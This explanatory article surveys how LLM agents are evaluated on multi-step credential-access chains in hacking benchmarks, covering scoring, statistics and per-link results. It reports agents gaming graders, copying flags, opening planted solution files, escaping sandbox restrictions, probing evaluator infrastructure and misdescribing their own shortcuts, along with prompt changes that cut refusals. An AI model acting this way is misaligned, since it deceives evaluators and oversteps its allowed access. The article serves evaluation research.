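# Can LLM Agents Chain Multi-Step Tool Use for Credential Access?

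## What is a credential-access chain, and what does it ask of an agent?

A credential-access chain is a sequence of steps in which someone obtains a credential and then uses it to act on a computer system as the credential's owner. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, cryptographic key or access token. The steps form a chain because later ones need what earlier ones produced. For example, someone must find a password before logging in with it. Criminals follow such chains in real intrusions. Penetration testers also follow them, with permission from the organisations that hire them to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

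Since about 2023, researchers have also used these chains to test agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Testers used to rely on fixed questions and short conversations. Wolfe, in *Agent Evaluation*, describes a shift towards testing systems that work over long periods and interact with an environment. A credential-access chain is a test of this newer kind. It is relevant to computer security, and it is also a fairly clean test of whether an agent can carry a plan through many dependent steps.

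### The agent loop

An LLM by itself takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes it an agent. The scaffold sends the model a statement of the task and a description of the available tools. The model produces some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request to run one command or program. The scaffold runs the command or program on the test machine, appends the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model for the next turn. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models, define agent evaluations by this "multi-turn feedback loop". The full record of reasoning, calls and outputs in one run is called its trace.

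Alternating written reasoning with action is called ReAct, after a framework by Yao and colleagues. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) count this framework among the foundations of current agents. The reasoning lets the model manage its plan, and the actions give it facts it could not have known beforehand, such as which files are on a machine.

In the basic loop, the model carries only this growing text from one turn to the next. The text must fit in the context window, the most a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Early context windows were small. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) note in *LLMs as Hackers* that the first tests of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing assistant from 2023, ran GPT-3.5 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and GPT-4 with about 32,000. Windows have grown since, but a single program can print thousands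 of lines, so scaffolds still cut or summarise older material. An earlier prototype by Happe and Cito had an optional module for this. If a summary drops a detail, the agent loses it unless it saved the detail in a file and looks there again.

A run also needs a stopping rule. It can end when the model declares the task finished or when the scaffold detects that the agent has reached the goal. Otherwise it continues until it uses up a budget, which the evaluator can set in tokens, tool calls or hours. An agent that fails under a small budget might have succeeded under a larger one, so a success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

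### Passwords, hashes and guessing

If a system stores passwords as plain text, anyone who copies the file gets all of them. A well-designed system therefore stores a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way function. The hash is easy to compute from the password, but there is no practical way to reverse the function. When a user logs in, the system hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

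The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets such rules for government online services. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires systems to hash each password with a salt, a random value that differs from user to user, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. It also requires a hashing scheme that can be adjusted to need more computation, which makes every guess slower for a thief. Practice lags behind these requirements. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists seven data breaches as examples, three of which exposed passwords in plain text.

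Attackers can still guess passwords that are stored as hashes. At the login page, the system controls how fast they can guess, and NIST requires it to disable the password after no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. Attackers who have copied the hashes can work offline, hashing each guess and comparing the result with the copy. They don't contact the original system, so it can't limit their attempts. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, attackers can compute many billions of hashes per second this way.

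*Pushing on String*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that we should expect at most about a million guesses per account from an online attack, and at least about a hundred trillion from a credible offline attack. One graphics processor making a billion guesses a second would need about 28 hours to make a hundred trillion guesses. A deliberately slow hashing scheme would make this take much longer.

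Offline cracking often succeeds because people choose passwords badly. Tran and colleagues explain that these choices cluster around familiar words, names, birth dates, and small variations on passwords already in use elsewhere. In 1979, Morris and Thompson described guessing passwords from dictionary words with simple alterations. Attackers later used large tables of precomputed hashes until salting made the tables useless, and attention moved to guessing the likeliest passwords first, with leaked passwords as the guide. Composition rules help less than one would hope. NIST gives the example of a user who wants "password" and, when required to add a capital letter and a symbol, chooses "Password1!". *Pushing on String* cites a study of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University in which 48% were guessed within a hundred trillion attempts, even though the policy required eight characters and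 four character types.

An agent might recover a password from its hash in seconds, after a long time, or never, and it cannot tell which from the hash alone. The designer of a test determines the difficulty in advance by choosing the password.

### Accounts and privileges

An account is an identity on a system together with a set of permissions, or privileges, that determine which files it may read, which programs it may run, and which settings it may change. Administrators have many more privileges than ordinary users, and on Linux machines the account called root can do practically anything. Company networks often have a central directory of accounts, and its top administrator has the highest permissions on the whole network.

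Privilege switching means switching to another account, usually one with more rights. It overlaps with privilege escalation, which Happe and colleagues describe as making a system perform operations that the current user should not be allowed to perform. Escalation often relies on a bug or a careless setting. A switch with a valid password needs no bug, because the system is working as intended. That also worries defenders, because legitimate credentials make an intruder harder to detect, as MITRE's *Credential Access* notes.

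One credential tends to lead to others, because a new account gives the attacker access to files that the old one did not, and the attacker can search those for more credentials. *Pushing on String* reports a study of a corporate network with more than 100,000 machines, in which an attacker starting from any one of 98.1% of the machines could have compromised 1,000 more. The article itself estimates that an attacker with a tenth of an organisation's accounts, and probably with far fewer, effectively controls everything that passwords protect there.

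### The five links

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave. Its top level lists 15 tactics, which are the goals behind an intruder's actions. Older papers count 14 because MITRE split one tactic in two in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). One tactic is Credential Access, the attempt to steal account names and passwords. Neighbouring tactics include Discovery, which is finding out what an environment contains, Privilege Escalation, and Lateral Movement, which is moving from one machine to another. A credential-access chain runs through several of these tactics. Happe and colleagues point out that ATT&CK is an unordered taxonomy and does not describe paths of attack, so an agent has to work out the path for itself.

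In the abstract, the path has five links.

| Link | What the agent must carry forward | What shows success |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relevant file | Where the file is and why it looked promising | The file exists and holds credential material |
| Read it | The exact contents, and which account each secret belongs to | The contents appear in the output, and no refusal for lack of rights |
| Recover a secret from it | The secret, still paired with its account | A guess reproduces the stored hash |
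| Act as the account | Which account is now active, and on which machine | The system accepts the credential |
| Confirm the new access and use it | What the new account can reach | The system reports the new identity, and something closed to the old account opens |

Cracking is not always necessary. The file may hold the password in plain text, and some systems accept the hash itself as proof of identity.

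Ordinary security software has long been able to perform some of these links separately, but it tends not to use the result of one in the next. Happe and Cito describe a vulnerability scanner that finds a text file with account details on a shared drive and then does not use them in any of its other tests. Rule-based scripts for finding weaknesses on Linux have the same limitation, since they cannot recognize that a stored email contains a password. An LLM can read the email, and a chain tests whether it then uses the password sensibly, perhaps forty tool calls later.

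Evaluators like this kind of task partly because its checks are objective, or nearly so. No judge has to decide whether an agent's work was good, because a guess either matches the hash or doesn't. For the final goal, designers often borrow the flag from the capture-the-flag contests that human testers train on. The flag is a file with a unique identifier, placed where only an agent with the right access can read it. Checks on the earlier links also let evaluators give partial credit. Automatic checks can still mislead, as Hamin and Edelman found when models reached the scored result by a route the designers had not intended.

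Because each link depends on earlier ones, an agent's memory matters. Suppose an agent gets one character wrong when copying a long hash. The cracking program may well accept the faulty hash, but every guess will fail, even the correct password. The agent would see the same result if the password were simply too strong, so it may wrongly conclude that the account is a dead end and use the rest of its budget elsewhere. Later outputs may never reveal the mistake. Each extra link adds another chance for this kind of mistake, so errors compound.

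Cracking also makes time a factor, which most tests of language models leave out. A search that has run for ten minutes without success looks the same whether the answer is one minute away or was never among the guesses. The agent has to judge whether to wait, try a different set of guesses, look for another credential in the meantime, or give up. Waiting may use no tokens but take hours, and which of those matters depends on the limits the evaluator has set. Human testers make this judgement all the time. A model that sees only the output of its last call has less to base it on, unless the scaffold also provides the elapsed time.

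Switching accounts can also fail in a less obvious way. A system can accept a password and open a session as the new user, while the scaffold runs the agent's next call in a fresh session as the old one. If that call is refused and the agent hasn't checked which account it is using, it may wrongly conclude that the new account lacks the rights it needs. Confirming the account is therefore a separate link in the chain.

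### Doing, choosing and keeping track

A chain can fail because of quite different weaknesses, and the completion rate, the share of runs that reach the final goal, does not separate them. It helps to distinguish three abilities. Doing a link means carrying out a chosen step, which involves forming a correct tool call, reading the output properly and repairing mistakes. Choosing the next link means deciding what is worth trying given what the agent has found so far, including when to drop a line of work. Keeping track of state means maintaining an accurate record of files, secrets, accounts and failed attempts, and of which user the agent is currently acting as on which machine.

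An agent might recover the password of a second account but never manage to act as that account, and its trace might show why. The agent may have made the right attempt in a form the system could not accept, which is a failure of execution. It may have kept searching for more files instead of using the password, which is a failure of choice. Or it may have tried the password on the wrong account because a summary had omitted which account the password belonged to.

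Early agent builders made similar distinctions. PentestGPT had one module to reason about what to attempt and another to write the commands, and it kept its findings in a task tree, a structured to-do list outside the model's running text. Happe and colleagues report that this was meant to make better use of long-term memory and keep the model from repeating attacks it had already tried. A human operator ran the commands and could correct errors in them, so PentestGPT's results reflect the choice of steps more than their execution. Happe and Cito's 2025 prototype kept the task tree but removed the human operator. Their earlier prototype had neither a separate planner nor a task tree, and one model managed everything in a single loop.

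A score on a chain thus measures the model and its scaffold together. A scaffold that lists every recovered password does some of the tracking for the model, and a prompt that names the next step makes some of the choices. The abilities are also hard to separate. An agent that tries the same failed password three times may be choosing badly or may have lost the record of its first two attempts, and evaluators have to read the trace to tell which.

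## How are chains scored, and when does a score mislead?

The simplest score for a chain is its completion rate, which is how often an agent reaches the final goal. Most readers want to know this, since an agent that stops one link short has not gained the access it was after. But an agent that fails at the last link scores the same zero as one that fails at the first, and on a hard chain every agent in a comparison may score zero. Evaluators therefore also count partial progress, and some repeat each run to see how reliably an agent succeeds.

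### Several scores from the same runs

Designers give partial credit by dividing the task into checkpoints, milestones that an observer can verify. A run's checkpoint score is the share of checkpoints it passes, and evaluators usually average this score over several runs. On cyber ranges, which are isolated simulated networks, they tend to report the mean number of steps completed rather than the share.

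Suppose an agent attempts the five-link chain from the previous section three times. It completes all five links once and stops after two links in each of the other runs. It completes nine of fifteen links in total, a mean of three per run, or 60%, but it completes the whole chain in only one run, or 33%. That is enough for someone who needs one success in three tries, but not for someone who needs the agent to succeed every time.

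Those last two standards have formulas. Let p be the chance that a single run succeeds, and let the runs be independent of each other. The chance of at least one success in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of success in all k runs is p^k. With p at one third and k at three, the agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once and a 4% chance of succeeding every time. An attacker who can retry for free cares about the first figure, and a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares about the second. Where a failed attempt sets off an alarm, retries are not free and pass@k is too generous.

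Both formulas also assume that every run is on the same task. If a benchmark has two chains, one that the agent always completes and one that it never does, the average success rate is 50%. Putting that average into the pass@3 formula gives 87.5%, but the true figure is 50%, because the agent solves only one of the two chains however often it tries.

Completion rates can also change a lot when the success rate per link changes only a little. If an agent passes each of n links with the same chance q, and one failure ends the run, it completes the chain with probability q^n. On a 32-link chain, raising q from 95% to 98% lifts the completion rate from 19% to 52%, while the mean number of links completed rises from about 15 to 23. Real agents can retry a failed link, and real links differ in difficulty, so the formula is too simple to predict results. But it explains why two models with similar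 success rates per link can have very different completion rates.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports both the completion rate and the average number of steps completed for The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. If the three complete runs count for 32 steps each, the other seven averaged about 18, so the mean of 22 describes neither group well. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to the news site The Decoder, so most of the gap between the two models comes from Mythos Preview's three complete runs.

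### How little ten runs settle

Three successes in ten attempts is a 30% completion rate, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that the result leaves plausible, runs from about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate just under 7% would succeed three or more times in about one of every forty such experiments, and three or fewer successes would be about as rare at a true rate of 65%.

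In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that one is twice as good as the other. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 in 10. If the two models were equally able and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time.

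Scores of zero are just as uncertain. An agent that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%, and one that fails all three runs could have a rate of up to 71%. Narrowing the interval takes many more runs. Even with 30 successes in 100, it is still 21% to 40%. Few evaluators will do a hundred runs on a range where one run can take hours and tens of millions of tokens.

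Evaluators like mean steps completed partly because it carries more information per run than success or failure alone. But ten runs of 32 steps still give only ten independent observations, not 320, because a run that gets stuck at step six never attempts most of the later steps.

### Checkpoints from write-ups

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark that sets checkpoints for complete hacking challenges and judges whether a run has passed them. All ten challenges come from HackMyVM, a site that distributes deliberately vulnerable virtual machines (whole computers simulated in software) for practice. The team took only challenges of low to moderate difficulty that an agent could solve from a command line and that had a write-up, a published account of the solution.

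The agent works on one virtual machine with security tools and attacks another over a private network. It can set how long to wait for a command to return, which matters for slow jobs such as guessing passwords. It can also search the web through a filter that removes write-ups and flags. Each run begins from a clean copy of both machines and ends after at most 60 steps. Every five steps, the scaffold prompts the agent to reflect and state its plan.

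Al-Kaswan and colleagues derived an ordered list of pass-or-fail checkpoints from each write-up, such as recovering a credential or gaining administrator rights. A checkpoint records an outcome, so the agent may use any tool to reach it. But if a write-up skips a step or describes only one of several routes, an agent could make real progress that no checkpoint covers. They say they saw no such case when they labelled runs by hand.

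Labelling by hand was slow. Raters needed several hours for each of their first traces and later just under one hour. Four raters labelled 60 traces, two raters to each trace, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of labels when chance would give 60%, kappa is 0.75. The raters' kappa averaged 0.78, so people can apply these checkpoints fairly consistently.

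The team labelled the rest with two language models in sequence. One summarises the trace, and the other reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. The best of the twelve pairings they tried, with Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, agreed with the human raters at a kappa of 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries for the same judge, kappa fell to −0.26, which is worse than chance. The judge never sees the original trace, so it can't recover evidence that the summary leaves out.

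The 0.72 is probably a little too high, because it is the best of twelve results on the same 60 traces. Those traces came from only three models, two of which are among the ten that DeepRed ranks. Nobody has checked the automatic labels against human ones for the other eight ranked models.

The team chose the ten models under a price cap of $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and ran each model three times on each challenge. The results therefore cover models that a practitioner on a budget might have used in early 2026 and exclude the most expensive models of that time.

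| Model | Mean checkpoint score | Mean steps used (limit 60) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% | 57.0 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% | 59.9 |
| Devstral 2512 | 21% | 53.2 |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% | 59.7 |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 48.9 |
| Nova-2 Lite | 13% | 55.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 5% | 43.6 |

The best score, 35%, measures checkpoints reached, not challenges completed. In preliminary testing, no agent captured the final flag on any challenge, and the team set aside a harder set of 20 for future models. A completion rate would probably have been zero for every agent. On checkpoints, the strongest model scored seven times as high as the weakest, and scores ranged from 25% on the easiest challenge to 10% on the hardest.

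Several agents reached the 60-step limit on almost every run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that most progress came in the first 20 steps, which suggests that a higher limit alone would not have raised the low scores much. Using more tokens did not reliably raise scores either. MiMo-V2 Flash averaged 58 million tokens per challenge and scored far lower than GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which averaged 32 million.

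### Subtasks that give hints

DeepRed applies its checkpoints after the run, and the agent never sees them. An older method gives the checkpoints to the agent as questions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking contests and broke each into subtasks. For example, the agent must first name the file that holds the account credentials, then answer a question about each later step until it submits the flag.

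This yields three scores. Unguided performance is success on the whole task without the questions. Subtask-guided performance is success on the final question after the agent has received all the earlier ones. Subtask performance is the share of questions the agent answers correctly. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, which captured the flag. Its subtask score is therefore 4/5 and its subtask-guided score is 1.

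A different model led on each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest unguided performance at 17.5%, GPT-4o the highest guided performance at 17.5%, and OpenAI's o1-preview the highest subtask performance at 46.8%, although o1-preview completed only 10% of the tasks unguided. The subtask questions tell the agent what to look for next, so subtask performance is a poor measure of whether it could have found the steps alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with guidance, at 15%.

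Those figures come from one attempt per task. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts and kept the best, its unguided score rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and its subtask score from 28.7% to 40.1%. A reader who compared one model's best-of-three score with another's single-attempt score could easily mistake the effect of extra attempts for greater ability.

The models of 2024 are outdated, and Cybench is no longer a useful measure of the frontier. Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, notes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that leading models' scores on Cybench have reportedly risen from single digits to practically 100% in about two years. Irregular argues for longer scenarios and for scoring the difficulty of each step before any model attempts them.

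Checkpoint scores usually give every checkpoint equal weight, so identifying a service earns as much as taking over an administrator's account. SOLVE+ does not score an agent's run, but it could show how much that simplification matters. Designers rate each step on a scale from 0 to about 10, according to how hard it would be for a human. To combine n step ratings s₁ to sₙ, they use

scenario score = orch/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

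where orch rates the difficulty of planning and holding the whole operation together. The exponentials make the hardest step dominate. Two steps rated 3.0 combine to only 3.7, before the planning term.

In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian espionage group, the step that reuses stolen credentials to reach a second machine has a difficulty rating of 3.4, and a later collection step has a rating of 0.8. An equal-weight score gives an agent the same credit for passing either step. But the ratings are human judgements of what is hard for humans, and may not match what is hard for a model.

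### False successes

A false success is a run that passes the check without showing the ability the check is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds. Solution contamination occurs when the agent gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming occurs when it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found misleading scores in its own records. On Cybench, agents running GPT-5 and o3 sometimes found write-ups of the contests online, and in some cases copied the flag directly from them. Agents also found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw, GPT-4o overloaded a server until it stopped responding. The grader checked only that the server was down, so it recorded a success.

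Such successes were rare. Hamin and Edelman found them in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and at least 4.8% of those for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none had guessed correctly. A failed guess doesn't inflate the score, but it uses up part of the budget.

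Those low rates partly reflect how seldom agents had access to an answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) deliberately gives them access. It starts from Terminal Bench, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks that includes some password recovery, and adds a folder with the reference solution and the held-out tests to each environment. Monitors log any access to those files, which counts as a hack. Because the log is automatic, nobody has to judge from the trace whether the agent cheated.

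Five agents ran every task under five levels of instruction, for 2,225 runs in all. The levels ranged from the ordinary task with no warning to a prompt with an instruction not to read the folder. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "A vulnerability may exist; avoid it" | "An information leak may exist; don't exploit it" | Told not to access solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
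|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

*The column headings paraphrase the instructions.*

Roth and colleagues treat the vague warning in the second column as the most realistic case, because a designer can't describe a leak they don't know about. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning than without it, and in one trace it reasoned its way to treating the reference solution as a legitimate way to solve the task. Each figure rests on fewer than 90 runs, so the differences among GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 in that column could easily be chance, but the gap between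 them and Gemini is too large to be.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to recover the password of an encrypted archive as one link in a credential chain. The prompt had warned it about a possible information leak. Claude first tested a long list of known passwords and worked out that the search would take hours. It then opened the reference solution to see which method the task's author had intended. In its reasoning, it distinguished this from looking up the answer itself, which was in the test file. Claude then switched to the reference solution's method, a different kind of search that finds short numeric passwords quickly.

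An automatic check on the recovered password could not distinguish this run from an honest one. The agent did the cracking itself, but the decision that made cracking feasible came from the author's notes. The run therefore does not test whether the agent can judge when to wait and when to change approach. This was rare for this model, which opened the planted files in only 2 of 88 runs at that level of instruction.

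The first column is hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the text they print says only that the folder holds reference solutions and tests for validating the tasks. An agent with no other warning might reasonably have thought it was allowed to look. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had looked and offered to redo the work. Explicit bans can be ambiguous too. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the files might still be acceptable.

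These percentages also measure how often agents opened the files, whether or not doing so led them to pass the task, so they are not rates of false success. The monitors miss any shortcut that doesn't go through the folder, so reward hacking (satisfying a check while defeating its purpose) could be more common than the percentages suggest. The experiment does show that many agents will use an answer if they come across one. They did so more often on tasks that took longer to solve honestly, and long credential chains involve plenty of slow work.

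AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model in its analysis at least sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5 models cheated mostly by attacking other systems and searching the internet, while Claude models got around their sandbox restrictions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. METR, another evaluator, had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, as a later section explains.

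Asking the model is a poor substitute for that review. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not discuss the shortcut. Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so CAISI uses language models to search its transcripts and has people confirm the cases of successful cheating that the models find. This is faster, but an automatic reader can miss important details, as DeepRed's trouble with summaries shows.

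Even when the agent doesn't cheat, an evaluator's mistake can make a chain easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a network configuration error on Zero Energy, one of AISI's hardened ranges, gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

### False failures

Scores can also understate a model's ability, probably most often because the budget is small. The Decoder reports that performance on The Last Ones kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so a score at that limit is a lower bound on what the same model could do with more. Cybench allowed only 15 iterations for a whole unguided task.

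This makes it risky to compare budgets across benchmarks. In DeepRed, the agents mostly got lost early, and extra steps helped them little. On AISI's range, stronger models kept making progress with extra tokens. An evaluator can tell which case applies by plotting progress against the steps or tokens used. If the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score depends partly on the budget.

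Limits on output length and memory can also lower a score. Cybench normally allowed a model 2,000 output tokens per turn, but o1-preview often returned an empty response at that setting, so Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768. If they hadn't noticed, they would have recorded a formatting problem as a lack of hacking skill. Their agent also kept only the last three responses and outputs in memory, so on a longer chain it could lose a password it had found four turns earlier.

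Refusals can also make a score misleading, because a model that declines a task scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. Zhang and colleagues met refusals in early tests and changed the prompt to say that the agent was a security expert assessing a system. After that, only the two Claude models refused on ethical grounds, and only rarely. Counting refusals as failures can understate what a model is capable of, but it is correct when the evaluator wants to know what a member of the public could get the model to do.

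AISI had the safeguards disabled for its Zero Energy tests, so the results measure capability. They don't show whether the same model would perform the chain for an ordinary customer. When safeguards are on, a low score may show only that they worked in that test, even if the model could perform the chain without them.

Finally, the task itself may be broken. In July 2026, AISI described a hacking task that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. A simple tally would have counted each attempt as a failure by the model. One model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. In a milder case, Al-Kaswan and colleagues shut down a target machine during a DeepRed run, and the agent scanned the local network and began probing other systems until the team stopped it.

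## How well do agents handle each link on its own?

A score on a whole chain doesn't measure how well an agent handles the links it never reached. Evaluators can test those links by starting the agent partway along the chain, for example with a working account on one machine and a single weakness to find. They have done this repeatedly for privilege switching, often on the same twelve machines. Most evidence on file access comes from tests of other things, and hardly anyone seems to have measured how well agents crack passwords.

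### Files and tools

Almost every hacking task involves reading files and running programs. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted what went wrong when agents did this in tests that several governments' AI institutes ran together. For the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU AI Office and an Australian team tested two open models, identified only as Model E and Model F. The models attempted the 40 Cybench tasks and the 79 easier hacking tasks of a second benchmark, Intercode. Each model had ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and separate tools for shell commands and Python code.

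In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. The institutes were mainly interested in testing methods, so these rates are more useful for understanding how agents go wrong than for judging the best models of the time.

Common mistakes were getting a file path wrong, calling a tool by the wrong name, and trying to run Python scripts directly in the shell. Seah and colleagues also had a language model scan the Intercode transcripts. In about half of the runs, it flagged a file error, meaning the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. It almost never flagged a permissions problem. The agents weren't to blame for every file error, because the scan looked for obstacles in the tasks themselves. Nearly all of the 40 or so harder tasks also had trouble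 with internet access.

The scaffold cut off outputs that were too long, which affected about 3% of shell outputs for both models, 7.4% of Model E's Python outputs and 1.7% of Model F's. Those rates are low, but a credential chain can depend on one line of output, and an agent that misses that line may have no reason to look again.

Repetition was more common. Model E made identical tool calls at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Extra tokens do little to help an agent in such a loop. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely raised its success rate. Model F usually gave up long before it reached the limit.

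The testers then removed either the shell tool or the Python tool. They left both programs on the machine, and the prompt still listed the missing tool. The agents usually worked around the change, for example by running Python from the shell or shell commands from Python. Success rates fell, most sharply when Model E lost the shell tool, but removing a tool had no significant effect in a statistical model of all the variations.

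Token use rose much more clearly. On Intercode, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens for Model E and 372 million for Model F, which Seah and colleagues report as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. The second multiple is hard to believe. It implies that Model F used about 3 million tokens in total with the tool, but two runs at the 2.5-million limit would exceed that. Seah and colleagues say elsewhere that Model F hit the limit on Intercode about 4% of the time, which would be around 30 runs. The agents clearly used more tokens without the tool, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

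A workaround may be good enough on a short task, but on a long chain the extra calls use up budget that later links need. Results also varied a lot between attempts. Model F was inconsistent on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model E was inconsistent on 39.

### Guessing passwords and cracking hashes

A language model can guess passwords itself, or an agent can run a cracking program that makes the guesses. These are different skills, and a poor result on the first is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on the second.

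In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 fictional users with names, birth dates, hobbies and other personal details, and prompted three models to write ten likely passwords for each user. TinyLlama guessed 1.34% of the passwords, Falcon-RW-1B 0.64% and Flan-T5-Small 0.57%, ignoring differences in capital letters and symbols. A credential chain would require a guess whose hash matches that of the real password, and no guess did.

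All three models are very small, with at most about a billion parameters, and had no tools. Each answer could contain only 50 to 80 tokens, or five to eight per password, so some lists probably ended before the tenth guess. Flan-T5-Small scored the same with one guess as with ten, as it would if it usually produced only one usable guess.

The paper's comparison with older methods is unreliable. Rehman and colleagues give their rule-based method a success rate of 21.9% in a table but 33.07% in the text, and they call Flan-T5-Small the best model in their conclusion although TinyLlama scored higher. Even 21.9% is far above the models' scores, but testing on synthetic passwords favours any method that resembles the rule used to generate them.

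Language models can guess much better than this. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* presents PassLLM, a password-guessing framework, and tests it on 11 real password datasets. Given personal information about ordinary users, PassLLM guessed 12.54% to 31.63% of their passwords within 100 attempts. NIST's limit on failed login attempts is also 100, so guessing this well could help even an attacker who has no copy of the hashes.

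An agent with a copy of a hash doesn't need to guess as well, because a cracking program can try far more guesses. The agent has to recognise the type of hash, choose a suitable set of guesses, and notice when the search is taking too long. No one seems to have published a success rate for agents on this link alone, and the evidence is mostly individual cases. Roth and colleagues recorded one run in which Claude Opus 5 could operate the cracking program but looked up the reference solution when its first search proved too slow.

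### Switching to a more powerful account

Much of the evidence on privilege switching comes from hackingBuddyGPT, an open-source agent that Happe and colleagues built to get from an ordinary Linux account to root. They tested it on 12 virtual machines, each secure except for one planted flaw. The agent starts with the ordinary account's username and password and has 60 rounds to reach root. In each round it can run a command or test a credential.

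On six machines, the flaw involves a credential. Depending on the machine, root has a trivially weak password or the same password as the ordinary user, or the user can read root's password in a file or log in as root with a stored key. On four others, the ordinary user has overly broad permissions. The remaining two run scheduled jobs as root, and the user can interfere with those jobs.

Happe and colleagues also tried two kinds of help. One was a hint about the general type of flaw, for example that root's password might be stored in a file. The other replaced the agent's full history of commands and outputs with a short list of known facts, which the model updated after each command.

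| Machines solved, out of 12 | Full history | Short notes | Full history and hint | Short notes and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 2 | 6 | not reported |
| Llama3-70b | 3 | not reported | 4 | 1 |
| Llama3-8b | 0 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| Human tester | 9 | – | 11 | – |

*The memory settings apply only to the models.*

With the full history and no hint, GPT-4-turbo solved all four machines that had over-generous permissions but none of the six credential machines. With short notes, it solved four of those six. The notes averaged only 432 tokens, and Happe and colleagues think they helped because GPT-4-turbo also listed possible attacks to try next. The notes did not help weaker models. The table shows only one run per machine, so luck probably explains some of these differences. For example, Llama3-70b solved two credential machines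 without help.

In many failed runs, the agent had the credential but didn't use it. GPT-3.5-turbo repeatedly printed a file containing root's password, picked out the password and searched for it in the same file, but never tried to log in with it. Other agents read private keys but didn't use them, or found a database password but didn't check whether root had the same one. On the machines with scheduled jobs, agents sometimes changed the job to give themselves access, then failed to come back and use that access.

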